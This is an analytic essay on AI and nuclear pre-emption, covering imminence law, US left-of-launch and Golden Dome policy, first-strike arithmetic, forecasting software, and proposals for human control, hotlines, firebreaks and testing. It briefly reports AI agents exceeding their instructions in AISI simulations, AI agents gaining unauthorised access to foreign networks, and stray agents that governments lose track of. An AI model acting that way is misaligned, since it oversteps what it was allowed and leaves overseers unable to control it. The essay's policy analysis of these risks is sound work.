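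Governments disagree about how close an attack has to be before a state may use force to prevent it. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the idea of imminence had to change because terrorists and hostile states might give no visible warning. Two years later a UN panel accepted the use of force against an imminent attack, but wanted the Security Council to decide about more distant threats. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, opposes any widening of Article 51, the UN Charter's provision on self-defence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments also consider how likely and how severe the attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to stop it. Britain's attorney general endorsed this approach in 2017, but the International Court of Justice has never settled the question.

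Officials don't always distinguish pre-emption from prevention. In *Missile Defense/Missile Defeat*, his testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy called the recent American strikes on Iran necessary to address "the threat from Iran's nuclear ambitions" (Berkowitz, 2026). That is a preventive justification, because it doesn't refer to an imminent Iranian attack. However, the testimony was about missile defence and isn't Washington's full legal case.

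AI would make imminence harder to judge. Suppose a program reports a 70 per cent chance that a rival will launch missiles within three days. The forecast fails Webster's test, because three days leave time to warn the rival, disperse forces or negotiate, and a longer warning would leave more. It might pass Bethlehem's test if the rival's launchers are about to move into tunnels, because a government could then claim that this is its last good chance to strike.

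The program would also infer intentions from signs such as fuel trucks, radio traffic and troop movements, which are as consistent with preparing to defend as with preparing to attack. If the rival's leader hasn't yet decided whether to attack, data can't reveal the decision. A state that acts in self-defence also has to report to the Security Council, where a probability from secret software would be hard to check.

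### Left of launch, from a memo to Golden Dome

Military planners picture a missile attack as a timeline running from left to right and call everything before take-off "left of launch". Ways to stop a missile at that stage include cyber attacks, sabotage, jamming and air strikes. The practice predates the term. According to CSIS, Allied forces destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in the Second World War, but the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 showed how hard it can be to find missiles on the ground. A later US Air Force survey couldn't confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers.

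On 5 November 2014 Jonathan Greenert and Raymond Odierno, the heads of the US Navy and Army, told the defence secretary in a memo that missile threats were continuing to "outpace our active defense systems" (USNI News, 2015). They asked for a cheaper strategy that included "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense" (quoted in The New Republic, *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*). Non-kinetic means, such as jamming, work without a physical strike, but the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, describes the strategy as "based on a preemptive strike" and includes offensive force in it.

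In 2017, The New York Times reported a secret programme under President Obama to sabotage North Korean missile tests, but its journalists couldn't establish how many failed tests were due to sabotage and how many to poor engineering. The New Republic's claim that such methods proved effective is therefore stronger than the evidence.

The Department of Defense's 2019 *Missile Defense Review* made attacking missiles before launch one of three parts of missile defence, alongside interceptors and passive measures that limit damage. David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official, called the combination a "holistic package" in CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review*. Congress had already provided more than $700 million over two years, mainly to find and destroy North Korea's mobile missiles.

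The Pentagon would carry out these attacks only if deterrence and diplomacy had failed and a conflict "with a rogue state or within a region" had followed. For Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles, the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence. The 2019 policy didn't openly call for pre-emption, because destroying enemy missiles on the ground is an ordinary act of war once a war has begun. But a conflict "within a region" could be a war with China over Taiwan, in which American forces would have reason to attack DF-26 launchers that may be carrying nuclear warheads.

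US missile defence policy was already widening before the 2019 review. It followed a 1999 law calling for defence against a limited attack until 2016, when Congress rewrote the law with little debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the 2019 Missile Defense Review*.

President Trump went further in the executive order that created Golden Dome, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025). He told the defence secretary to plan for "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase". The planned shield covers attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes Russia and China, and the order drops the condition that a conflict must already have begun. However, the order doesn't authorise anyone to use these capabilities first.

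Lieutenant General Sean Gainey welcomed the change. He told Congress that defeating missiles before launch had been "neglected to date", according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Plan*. Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has been less consistent. His written statement to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (Guetlein, 2026), described a shield that would "expand decision space" and didn't mention left of launch. But he told a public hearing the same week that Golden Dome would include "left of launch" counterattacks, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The newspaper noted that the phrase often refers to cyber attacks. The word "counterattack" implies that the enemy has acted first, but Guetlein gave few details.

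In September 2026 he said the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, would defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reported that a spokesperson declined to add details, so it's unclear whether this stage includes attacking missiles before they are launched.

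### Shield or first strike?

US officials argue that Golden Dome makes war less likely. Berkowitz argued that it would protect American retaliatory forces as well as cities, so an enemy would have less to gain from striking first in a crisis. In 2019 the Department of Defense called missile defences stabilising partly because they give leaders an alternative to offensive strikes. These arguments support interceptors but don't justify attacks before launch, which are themselves offensive strikes. The better argument for such attacks is that a country already at war has no duty to wait for the enemy to launch its missiles, and that interceptors work better when fewer missiles arrive.

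Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the 2019 review for treating attacks on missiles as part of missile defence. She called the result "a kinetic version of left of launch". In The New Republic's account of her argument, this amounts to a first-strike capability, and Russia and China won't accept the American description of it as defence. Her criticism is convincing because rivals can observe satellites and missiles but cannot verify the conditions in a policy document. A president can also drop such conditions, as Trump did in 2025 with the ones his administration set in 2019. Some supporters also find the line hard to draw. At an event held by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), its founder, Riki Ellison, said of left of launch, "I don't think you can distinguish the fires [attacks with weapons] anymore".

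In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, Russia and China accused Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive strategic arms. They said Golden Dome would encourage the development of ways to destroy missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch. Both governments have an interest in weakening American defences and are building their own. According to the Pentagon's 2019 review, Russia keeps 68 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. But their complaint about striking missiles before launch matches the text of Trump's order.

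Chinese strategists' fear of Golden Dome doesn't depend on whether it works. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report that even respected Chinese technical experts tend to overestimate American capabilities. For example, prominent Chinese space experts simulated how the United States might use Starlink, a commercial satellite network, to intercept hundreds of Chinese missiles. Most foreign experts dismissed the analysis. Chinese strategists also widely assume that the United States would try to destroy China's whole arsenal in a nuclear confrontation. They may therefore react to the plan for Golden Dome long before they know what Congress will fund. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate majority leader thinks $18 billion of the funding requested for 2027 is unlikely to materialise.

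### South Korea and Japan

South Korea plans openly for pre-emption. Its Kill Chain, in development since the early 2010s, is a network of sensors and missiles for destroying North Korean missiles that are about to launch. The original plan allowed 30 minutes: one to detect a missile, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. That made sense when North Korean crews spent a long time fuelling a missile in the open. A solid-fuel missile can leave a tunnel and take off within minutes, so Kill Chain may now strike too late unless South Korea acts on earlier and weaker signs, and a forecasting program would be most tempting for that purpose.

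North Korea has responded with a law, adopted in September 2022, that allows nuclear use if its leaders judge that an attack on them or on their nuclear forces is imminent. The law also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, but it doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders. Each Korean state therefore plans to strike when it thinks the other is about to, so one side's preparations for a pre-emptive attack could lead the other to attack first.

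Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025. It lets the police and the armed forces enter and disable servers, including servers abroad, to stop serious cyber attacks before they do more damage. Officials normally need advance approval from an independent commission, but in urgent cases they can act first and report afterwards. The government treats these measures as falling short of the use of force, so it doesn't rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter. It plans to have the whole system working in 2027.

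Japan normally requires outsiders to approve the decision and South Korea's Kill Chain plan does not, even though a mistake by Kill Chain could start a nuclear war and one under the Japanese law would probably shut down somebody's server. This is because a cyber investigation usually leaves time to consult outsiders, while Kill Chain allows three minutes for the decision.

### The arithmetic of striking first

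In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how fear can lead two sides to attack. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

An illustrative calculation shows how better tracking could increase that fear. Suppose waiting and being struck costs a country 100, while striking first costs it 60 because the enemy's surviving weapons hit back. If *p* is the probability that the enemy will attack, waiting costs 100*p* on average. Striking first costs 60 whatever the enemy had planned, so it minimises the expected loss only if:

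100p > 60

The country should therefore wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If better tracking lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons and reduces its losses from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

Call the country with better tracking A and its rival B. B can do the same calculation, but it doesn't know how much A fears an attack. It thinks A's estimate of *p* could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, with every value equally likely.

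| A's cost of striking first | A strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than | Chance that A strikes, as B sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 0% |
| 40 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% |

B's tracking hasn't improved, so its threshold is still 60 per cent. Once A's cost falls below 20, B has reason to strike first. A can work this out, so it expects an attack and has reason to strike even if it didn't fear B at the start. Neither government wanted a war, and only A's ability to find B's weapons has changed.

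Missile defence adds to the effect. Suppose harm is measured by the number of missiles that land, and A's interceptors can stop ten. If B strikes first, 90 missiles land on A instead of 100. Without better tracking, 50 land on A if it strikes first, so its threshold falls only from 60 to 56 per cent. With better tracking, only ten of B's missiles survive to retaliate and the interceptors stop them all, so A's threshold falls from 10 per cent to zero. Good Authority, a political science website, similarly argues that a defence that would fail against Russia's or China's full arsenal might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Berkowitz's argument concerns B's decision. If the interceptors also protect A's retaliatory forces, B faces heavier retaliation for striking first, so its threshold rises. Golden Dome could therefore make an enemy less willing to strike first,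 while also increasing its fear of being attacked.

A threshold of zero would mean attacking a country that posed no threat, which shows how much the calculation leaves out:

- **Other choices.** In October 1962 military advisers urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and negotiated. Soviet forces there also had about 100 smaller nuclear warheads, whose presence American intelligence hadn't confirmed.
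- **Errors in the estimate.** If the tracking has a one in ten chance of failing, and failure costs 100, striking first costs 19 on average instead of 10.
- **The value of waiting.** A government that waits can still strike tomorrow, when it may know more. One that has struck can't take it back.
- **Everyone else's losses.** The calculation ignores deaths in the enemy country and treats the loss of ten cities as a good result. The United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and did not use it.

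The calculation also shows why secure retaliation matters. If an adversary's submarines guarantee that striking first would leave a state as badly off as being struck, then striking first isn't worthwhile, however much the state fears an attack.

### Can software predict or track a launch?

Rhombus Power, an American company, sells forecasting software to military customers. According to The New Republic, its Ambient program made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The company has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, says it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security agencies did.

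The success rate of 78 per cent doesn't show how well the program predicts missile launches. If ten of the 32,000 predictions had concerned launches and all ten had been wrong, the overall rate would still be about 78 per cent. If launches happen on one day in 1,000, even a program that always predicts "no launch" is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it never gives a warning.

Suppose a program gives the right answer 78 per cent of the time, both on days with a launch and on days without one. Over 1,000 days it would raise about 220 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct warning. Only about one warning in 280 would be real, far below even the 10 per cent threshold. But a leader who took "78 per cent accurate" to mean a 78 per cent chance of attack would think both thresholds had been passed and might strike.

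The New Republic also found advertisements for AI jobs connected with US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The advertisements show that contractors are hiring, but not that any program forecasts an enemy's nuclear launch.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a personal blog post that imagines a first strike in the mid-2030s, pimpale writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime. A surprise attack could hit them there, so tracking matters mainly after an alert, when the launchers disperse. At 40 km/h, a launcher can move 20 km during a missile's 30-minute flight, so the attacker has to follow it continuously. If software had a 95 per cent chance of keeping track of each of 60 launchers, independently of the others, it would lose three on average and have only about a 5 per cent chance of keeping track of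 them all.

The blog post suggests that satellites and AI could still find most dispersed launchers, though the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Its scenario relies on interceptors, including about 100,000 in space, to stop the missiles that survive. The scenario is therefore speculative, as the post acknowledges, but it explains why a government might worry about tracking and missile defence together.

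Shanahan warns that AI tracking of nuclear forces strengthens the case for striking first, and he thinks the danger grows if a state also automates its decisions or launch procedures. Yet he includes more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces among the uses that other scholars consider stabilising. Rhombus officials, for example, told Politico that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their software had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear escalation but wasn't. This is the company's own account, but the logic is sound. In the calculation above, tracking can lower A's estimate of the chance of an attack as well as the losses it expects from striking first. If A sees B's launchers parked at their bases, its estimate might fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and it would wait even if its threshold for striking were 10 per cent.

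This reassurance lasts only while the launchers stay parked. In a crisis, B may disperse them because A can see them, and A could then mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack.

### A drone, planted code and a hacker's server

The legal distinction depends on when and why a state acts, not on the technology. A state can use the same tool for prevention, pre-emption or a response to an attack that has already begun.

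| Tool | Prevention | Pre-emption | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone trailing a missile submarine | Sink it in peacetime because it might fire one day | Sink it as it prepares to fire | Sink it after the war has started |
| Code in a command network | Disable the network before any crisis | Disable it as the enemy prepares to launch | Disable it after the first missile takes off |
| Automated counter-attack on a server | Disable a server that hackers might use | Disable it just before a planned attack | Disable it during the attack |

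A drone that follows a submarine on the high seas isn't committing an armed attack, so the following alone doesn't give the submarine's owner a right to sink the drone. But if the drone has orders to fire when it detects the submarine preparing to launch, its owner has left software to judge whether an attack is imminent, and that software may be unable to contact anyone for hours. A missile submarine that slows, rises and opens its hatches may be about to start a nuclear war, or it may be holding an exercise. An officer ashore might know that the rival had announced a missile test, but the drone wouldn't have that information.

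A state has to plant code in an adversary's command network long before it needs to use it. Planting code to read messages is espionage, which international law doesn't generally prohibit, though many states regard an intrusion into their networks as a violation of their sovereignty. Using the code to disable nuclear forces could count as an armed attack if the effects were comparable to those of a physical strike. The state that planted the code can't count on keeping its access, because a routine software update may remove it. In a crisis, that creates pressure to use the code while it still works, before there is strong evidence that the adversary is attacking.

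A counter-attack on a hacker's server usually happens during an intrusion, so it looks the most like ordinary defence. But most intrusions fall well below an armed attack, so Article 51 doesn't apply. A state can instead take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's unlawful act. These are lawful only against the state responsible, but hackers often work through computers that belong to someone else. The server might be in a hospital in a third country, or in a network that also carries another government's military messages. Investigators may need days to find this out, but an automated system would disable the server within seconds.

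## Can rules and technical limits keep the decisions in human hands?

Since 2022, governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises cover the decision to launch, which no state has given to a machine as far as the public record shows. They cover much less of what drones, warning software and AI agents do before a leader faces that decision.

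### What governments have promised

| Commitment | What it covers | Force | Drones, warning and cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | US policy, which a later government can replace | Warning, at least in part |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy in a law, without a ban or penalty | None by name |
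| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, January 2023 text | Human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can revise it | Armed drones, but not unarmed ones or cyber operations |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear use | Voluntary; about 60 states, not including China | Unclear |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting | None |
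| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding | Warning, as part of the command system |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | A human involved in every major military operation | Oral | Possibly all, but undefined |

The American promise of 2022 is the most detailed from any nuclear-armed state. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls proposing in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks it got into the nuclear posture review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. McGuire never wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, and he expects it to greatly improve early warning. But the promise covers actions critical to informing the president's decision, so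 it should apply to warning software too, though the review doesn't list which actions count as critical. Saalman noted in February 2026 that the Trump administration had not released a review of its own, so it's unclear how far the promise still guides policy.

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear order. The policy guides officials but does not prohibit anything. A 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

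The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. It therefore doesn't cover an unarmed drone that follows a missile submarine, although a rival might find several such drones as alarming as an attack.

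Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement in Peru. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) overstates it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't even call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two readouts.

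GZERO Media (2024) reported that 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul that September adopted the non-binding blueprint. Pakistan joined, but China and India did not. According to SIPRI, officials from some states without nuclear weapons worried that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and the United States left the point out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking those states' support.

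Russia has made no formal promise on AI and nuclear weapons. The commander of its missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves room for Russia to change its position.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which covers the whole nuclear command system rather than the launch decision alone, by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. RSIS still sees the resolution as a basis for further talks.

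India, which had long avoided the subject, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported much wider support for a resolution on autonomous weapons in general.

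### Human control and human judgement

Human control usually means that a person can still intervene after a machine has started its task, while human judgement can come earlier. For example, a commander might study a chart, limit an armed drone to one area and one type of target, set a time limit and send it out. The commander has exercised judgement, but if the drone is then out of contact for 12 hours, nobody controls it during that time.

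The United States promises human control over nuclear weapons and human judgement over conventional ones. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has said the aim is to make sure machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Other states go further and say operators should be able to change a weapon's mission, interrupt it or switch the weapon off, according to SIPRI's summary of a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general. An undersea drone could meet the American standard but not this one. Russia rejects any discussion of "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement.

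A promise to keep nuclear use under human control can still leave many decisions to machines. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces with autonomous conventional weapons already in the region. After that single decision, the weapons would find and attack their targets by themselves. The US government could say that a human had made the decision, although machines would have chosen which launchers to hit and when.

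China has changed its wording more than once. At the UN in 2021 it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems". In 2024 it joined Biden in naming nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 white paper returned to the older phrase. That phrase could cover more weapons than the 2024 statement, including conventional ones that threaten nuclear forces. It could also let Beijing decide that a particular nuclear system isn't "relevant". Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may shift again, but it doesn't show that China controls its weapons any differently.

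### The US–China talks

Washington and Beijing began formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as a largely theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

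In September 2026 two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals that cover more than the launch decision. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them:

- **Sisson** wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure.
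- **Jiang** wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents.

These proposals would make a stray agent less likely to attack a nuclear network, but they wouldn't stop a general from ordering the same attack, and they don't deal with spying. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

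Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House set no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

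Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

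By mid-November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries had begun their dialogue and were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed".

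Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements don't include this. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, this is the broadest understanding so far. But a drone's return fire or an AI agent's cyber intrusion may not count as a "major" operation, though either could start a crisis.

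### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that military hotlines with China work in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer.

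Her argument also applies to an AI channel. A Chinese officer who discovered that a Chinese AI agent had entered an American network would probably need permission to report it. The American side could be slow because it may not know what has happened, as OpenAI didn't at first after the attack on Hugging Face.

The channel would be more useful if it didn't depend on a conversation. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have run centres that exchange notices of missile launches in a standard format. The US and Chinese governments could agree in advance on a similar notice to report that one of them had lost track of an agent and was investigating. Jiang has this kind of message in mind. If leaders authorised duty officers to send it without asking first, it could arrive within minutes. But the sender would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal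 a secret operation. A government could also send a false notice to cover a real attack, so the recipient would still have to protect its network.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can restrict military uses of AI through their contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company refused to let the military use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. McGuire points out that Anthropic argued that the technology isn't ready yet and didn't rule out autonomous weapons permanently.

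The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had raised a hypothetical case in the dispute, asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. The two sides disagreed about how Anthropic's chief executive had answered, and the company said it had already agreed to missile defence uses. The exchange doesn't show that Claude was going to control an interceptor. Contract terms are a weak safeguard between rivals, because a government can buy from another supplier and its adversary can't check how it uses the product.

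### Firebreaks

A firebreak is a built-in stop that keeps an automated system from continuing without a human decision. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to discuss putting firebreaks into their command systems. Engineers could also add them to drones that return fire and to software that disables attacking computers, to help counter reaction loops.

In the earlier example, each response is 1.2 times as strong as the last. If one side's system has to wait for an officer after three responses, the exchange ends after about a minute, at three times the strength of the first act, instead of growing for ten minutes. This works even if the other side's system has no limit, as long as it only reacts and doesn't start a new attack. A government can therefore reduce the danger of a reaction loop without an agreement.

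The drawback is that the last attack goes unanswered until an officer decides. An enemy who knows that the system stops after three responses could attack a fourth time. A rival also can't verify the limit, because operators can change the setting in minutes. A stop built into separate hardware would be harder to bypass. Permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, work on this principle.

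A drone that is out of contact can't receive permission to fire, so the safeguard has to be a standing rule to hold fire. Safeguards that stop a machine from acting on its own don't help when misleading software causes a leader to make a bad decision, because a human is already deciding.

### Separate networks

If nuclear and conventional forces used separate satellites, ground stations and cables, an enemy could attack the conventional links without appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. Malware would also be less likely to spread from one network to the other.

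Separation is expensive because the state has to build and staff much of its network twice. It may also make an enemy's nuclear planning easier, since a satellite that serves only nuclear forces is an unmistakable target. A rival could see the extra satellites and ground stations, which would be some evidence of separation, but it couldn't tell whether conventional orders still went through those meant for nuclear forces.

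The United States has been moving in the other direction. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces speaking in October 2024 of "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". It also reports that his successor said in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission. A more realistic step would be to separate only the last links that carry launch orders, and to keep automated defences from cutting them.

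### A ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command

States could promise not to disable each other's nuclear command systems, whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. Such a promise would go further than the proposals by Sisson and Jiang. It might do the most good by changing how a state runs its own forces, because commanders would have to tell agents which networks to avoid and would have to stop any operation that came too close to them.

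To obey a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear networks, each side would need to know which of the other's networks are nuclear. A complete list would also be a list of targets, and many of the networks also serve conventional forces. The ban would remove one of the main ways to stop missiles before launch, which is part of Washington's missile defence plans. The temptation to break it would be greatest in a severe crisis. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, most teams that had an exploit planned to use it in such a crisis.

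Nobody could confirm that a rival was keeping the promise. Even a victim that found an intruder would have to work out who had sent it and whether it was there to spy or to attack. A wider ban that included spying would remove the second uncertainty, but governments would be reluctant to accept it because espionage also helps them see when a rival is not preparing to attack.

### Rules for undersea drones

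A keep-out zone around submarine bases would make it harder for drones to follow missile submarines from port. The zone could exclude all foreign drones, so nobody would have to judge whether one was armed.

The coastal state could check compliance itself. If the zone extends 50 km from a base on a straight coast, its outer edge is a half-circle about 157 km long. Covering that edge would take 16 sensors if each could detect a drone within 5 km, or about 79 if the range were 1 km. Finding a drone doesn't prove who owns it, but a captured drone is better evidence than most cyber investigations produce.

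The zone would deprive other navies of their best chance to count and follow submarines, and it would also protect attack submarines that use the same base. Extending it to a whole bastion would be a much greater sacrifice, because it would keep the US Navy away from attack submarines that threaten its ships.

Outside such zones, navies could agree how drones should behave when they meet a submarine or a warship. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea that required ships to keep clear of one another, signal their movements and avoid simulated attacks. It didn't set rules for encounters between submerged submarines. A new agreement could require drones to hold fire and leave when they receive an agreed sound signal. That would help in peacetime, but in a war the enemy could use the signal to drive the drones away.

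### More time to decide

Longer decision times address the widest range of failures. They give officers a chance to check whether a warning is false, find out who owns a drone or restore a broken link. They also make bad advice from AI less dangerous.

The most direct step is to give up launch on warning, as Kimball recommends. A state that can retaliate from submarines would lose little by doing so, but one with few weapons that could survive an attack might fear losing its deterrent. SIPRI finds that states have become more attached to launch-on-warning postures. The US government thinks China may be moving towards one, partly because China is building more silos.

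A rival can't verify a promise to wait, since the same missiles could still launch within minutes. Physical changes are easier to check. For example, inspectors with access could confirm that a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles. But New START, the treaty that gave American and Russian inspectors such access, expired in February 2026. Separate storage also creates a risk, because a state that puts its warheads back on missiles during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack.

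### Testing and audits

Testing can reveal misclassified targets, false warnings and agents that exceed their instructions, as AISI's simulations did with GPT-6 Astra. SIPRI suggests that nuclear-armed states add AI failures to fail-safe reviews like the one the United States began in 2022. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

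Good tests take time and can delay useful software as well as dangerous software. They also can't cover everything. Two systems that each pass alone may still react badly to each other, and neither side will share its real system for a joint trial.

Verification is harder for software than for missiles, which inspectors can count. A state could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of a tested program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to check that the file was the same without reading it, but they could not tell whether a drone or command post was running that program. Sharing test methods is easier because it reveals less. Bessent said the United States expects to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release.

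### The case against limits

McGuire argues that a complete ban on autonomous weapons probably isn't militarily viable, and Vaddi thinks AI could give a president more time by detecting an attack sooner. These are reasonable arguments against broad rules such as "no AI in nuclear command", which could rule out a program that only looks for faulty sensors. They are weaker arguments against requiring an officer's approval before a machine does something that could provoke a rival.

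Some defences, such as a warship's close-in gun or interceptors in orbit, work badly or not at all if they have to wait for approval. A commander can give approval in advance, but the software must then detect when the approved conditions are met. A strict rule requiring human approval for each use would therefore impair missile defence much more than undersea surveillance, where a delay of minutes or hours often makes little difference.

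The hardest objection to answer is that countries might cheat. If faster software decided a battle, a country that followed the rules could lose to one that cheated. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing suspects that American controls are meant to hold it back.

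That is a strong reason not to depend on secret promises about speed. It matters less for limits that benefit a state whatever its rival does. McGuire would accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems for the foreseeable future, because he thinks they may add little to what missiles and crewed vehicles can already do. A navy that forbids its drones to fire near missile submarines without approval may lose some drones to a rival without such a rule, but it avoids sinking part of that rival's nuclear force by mistake.
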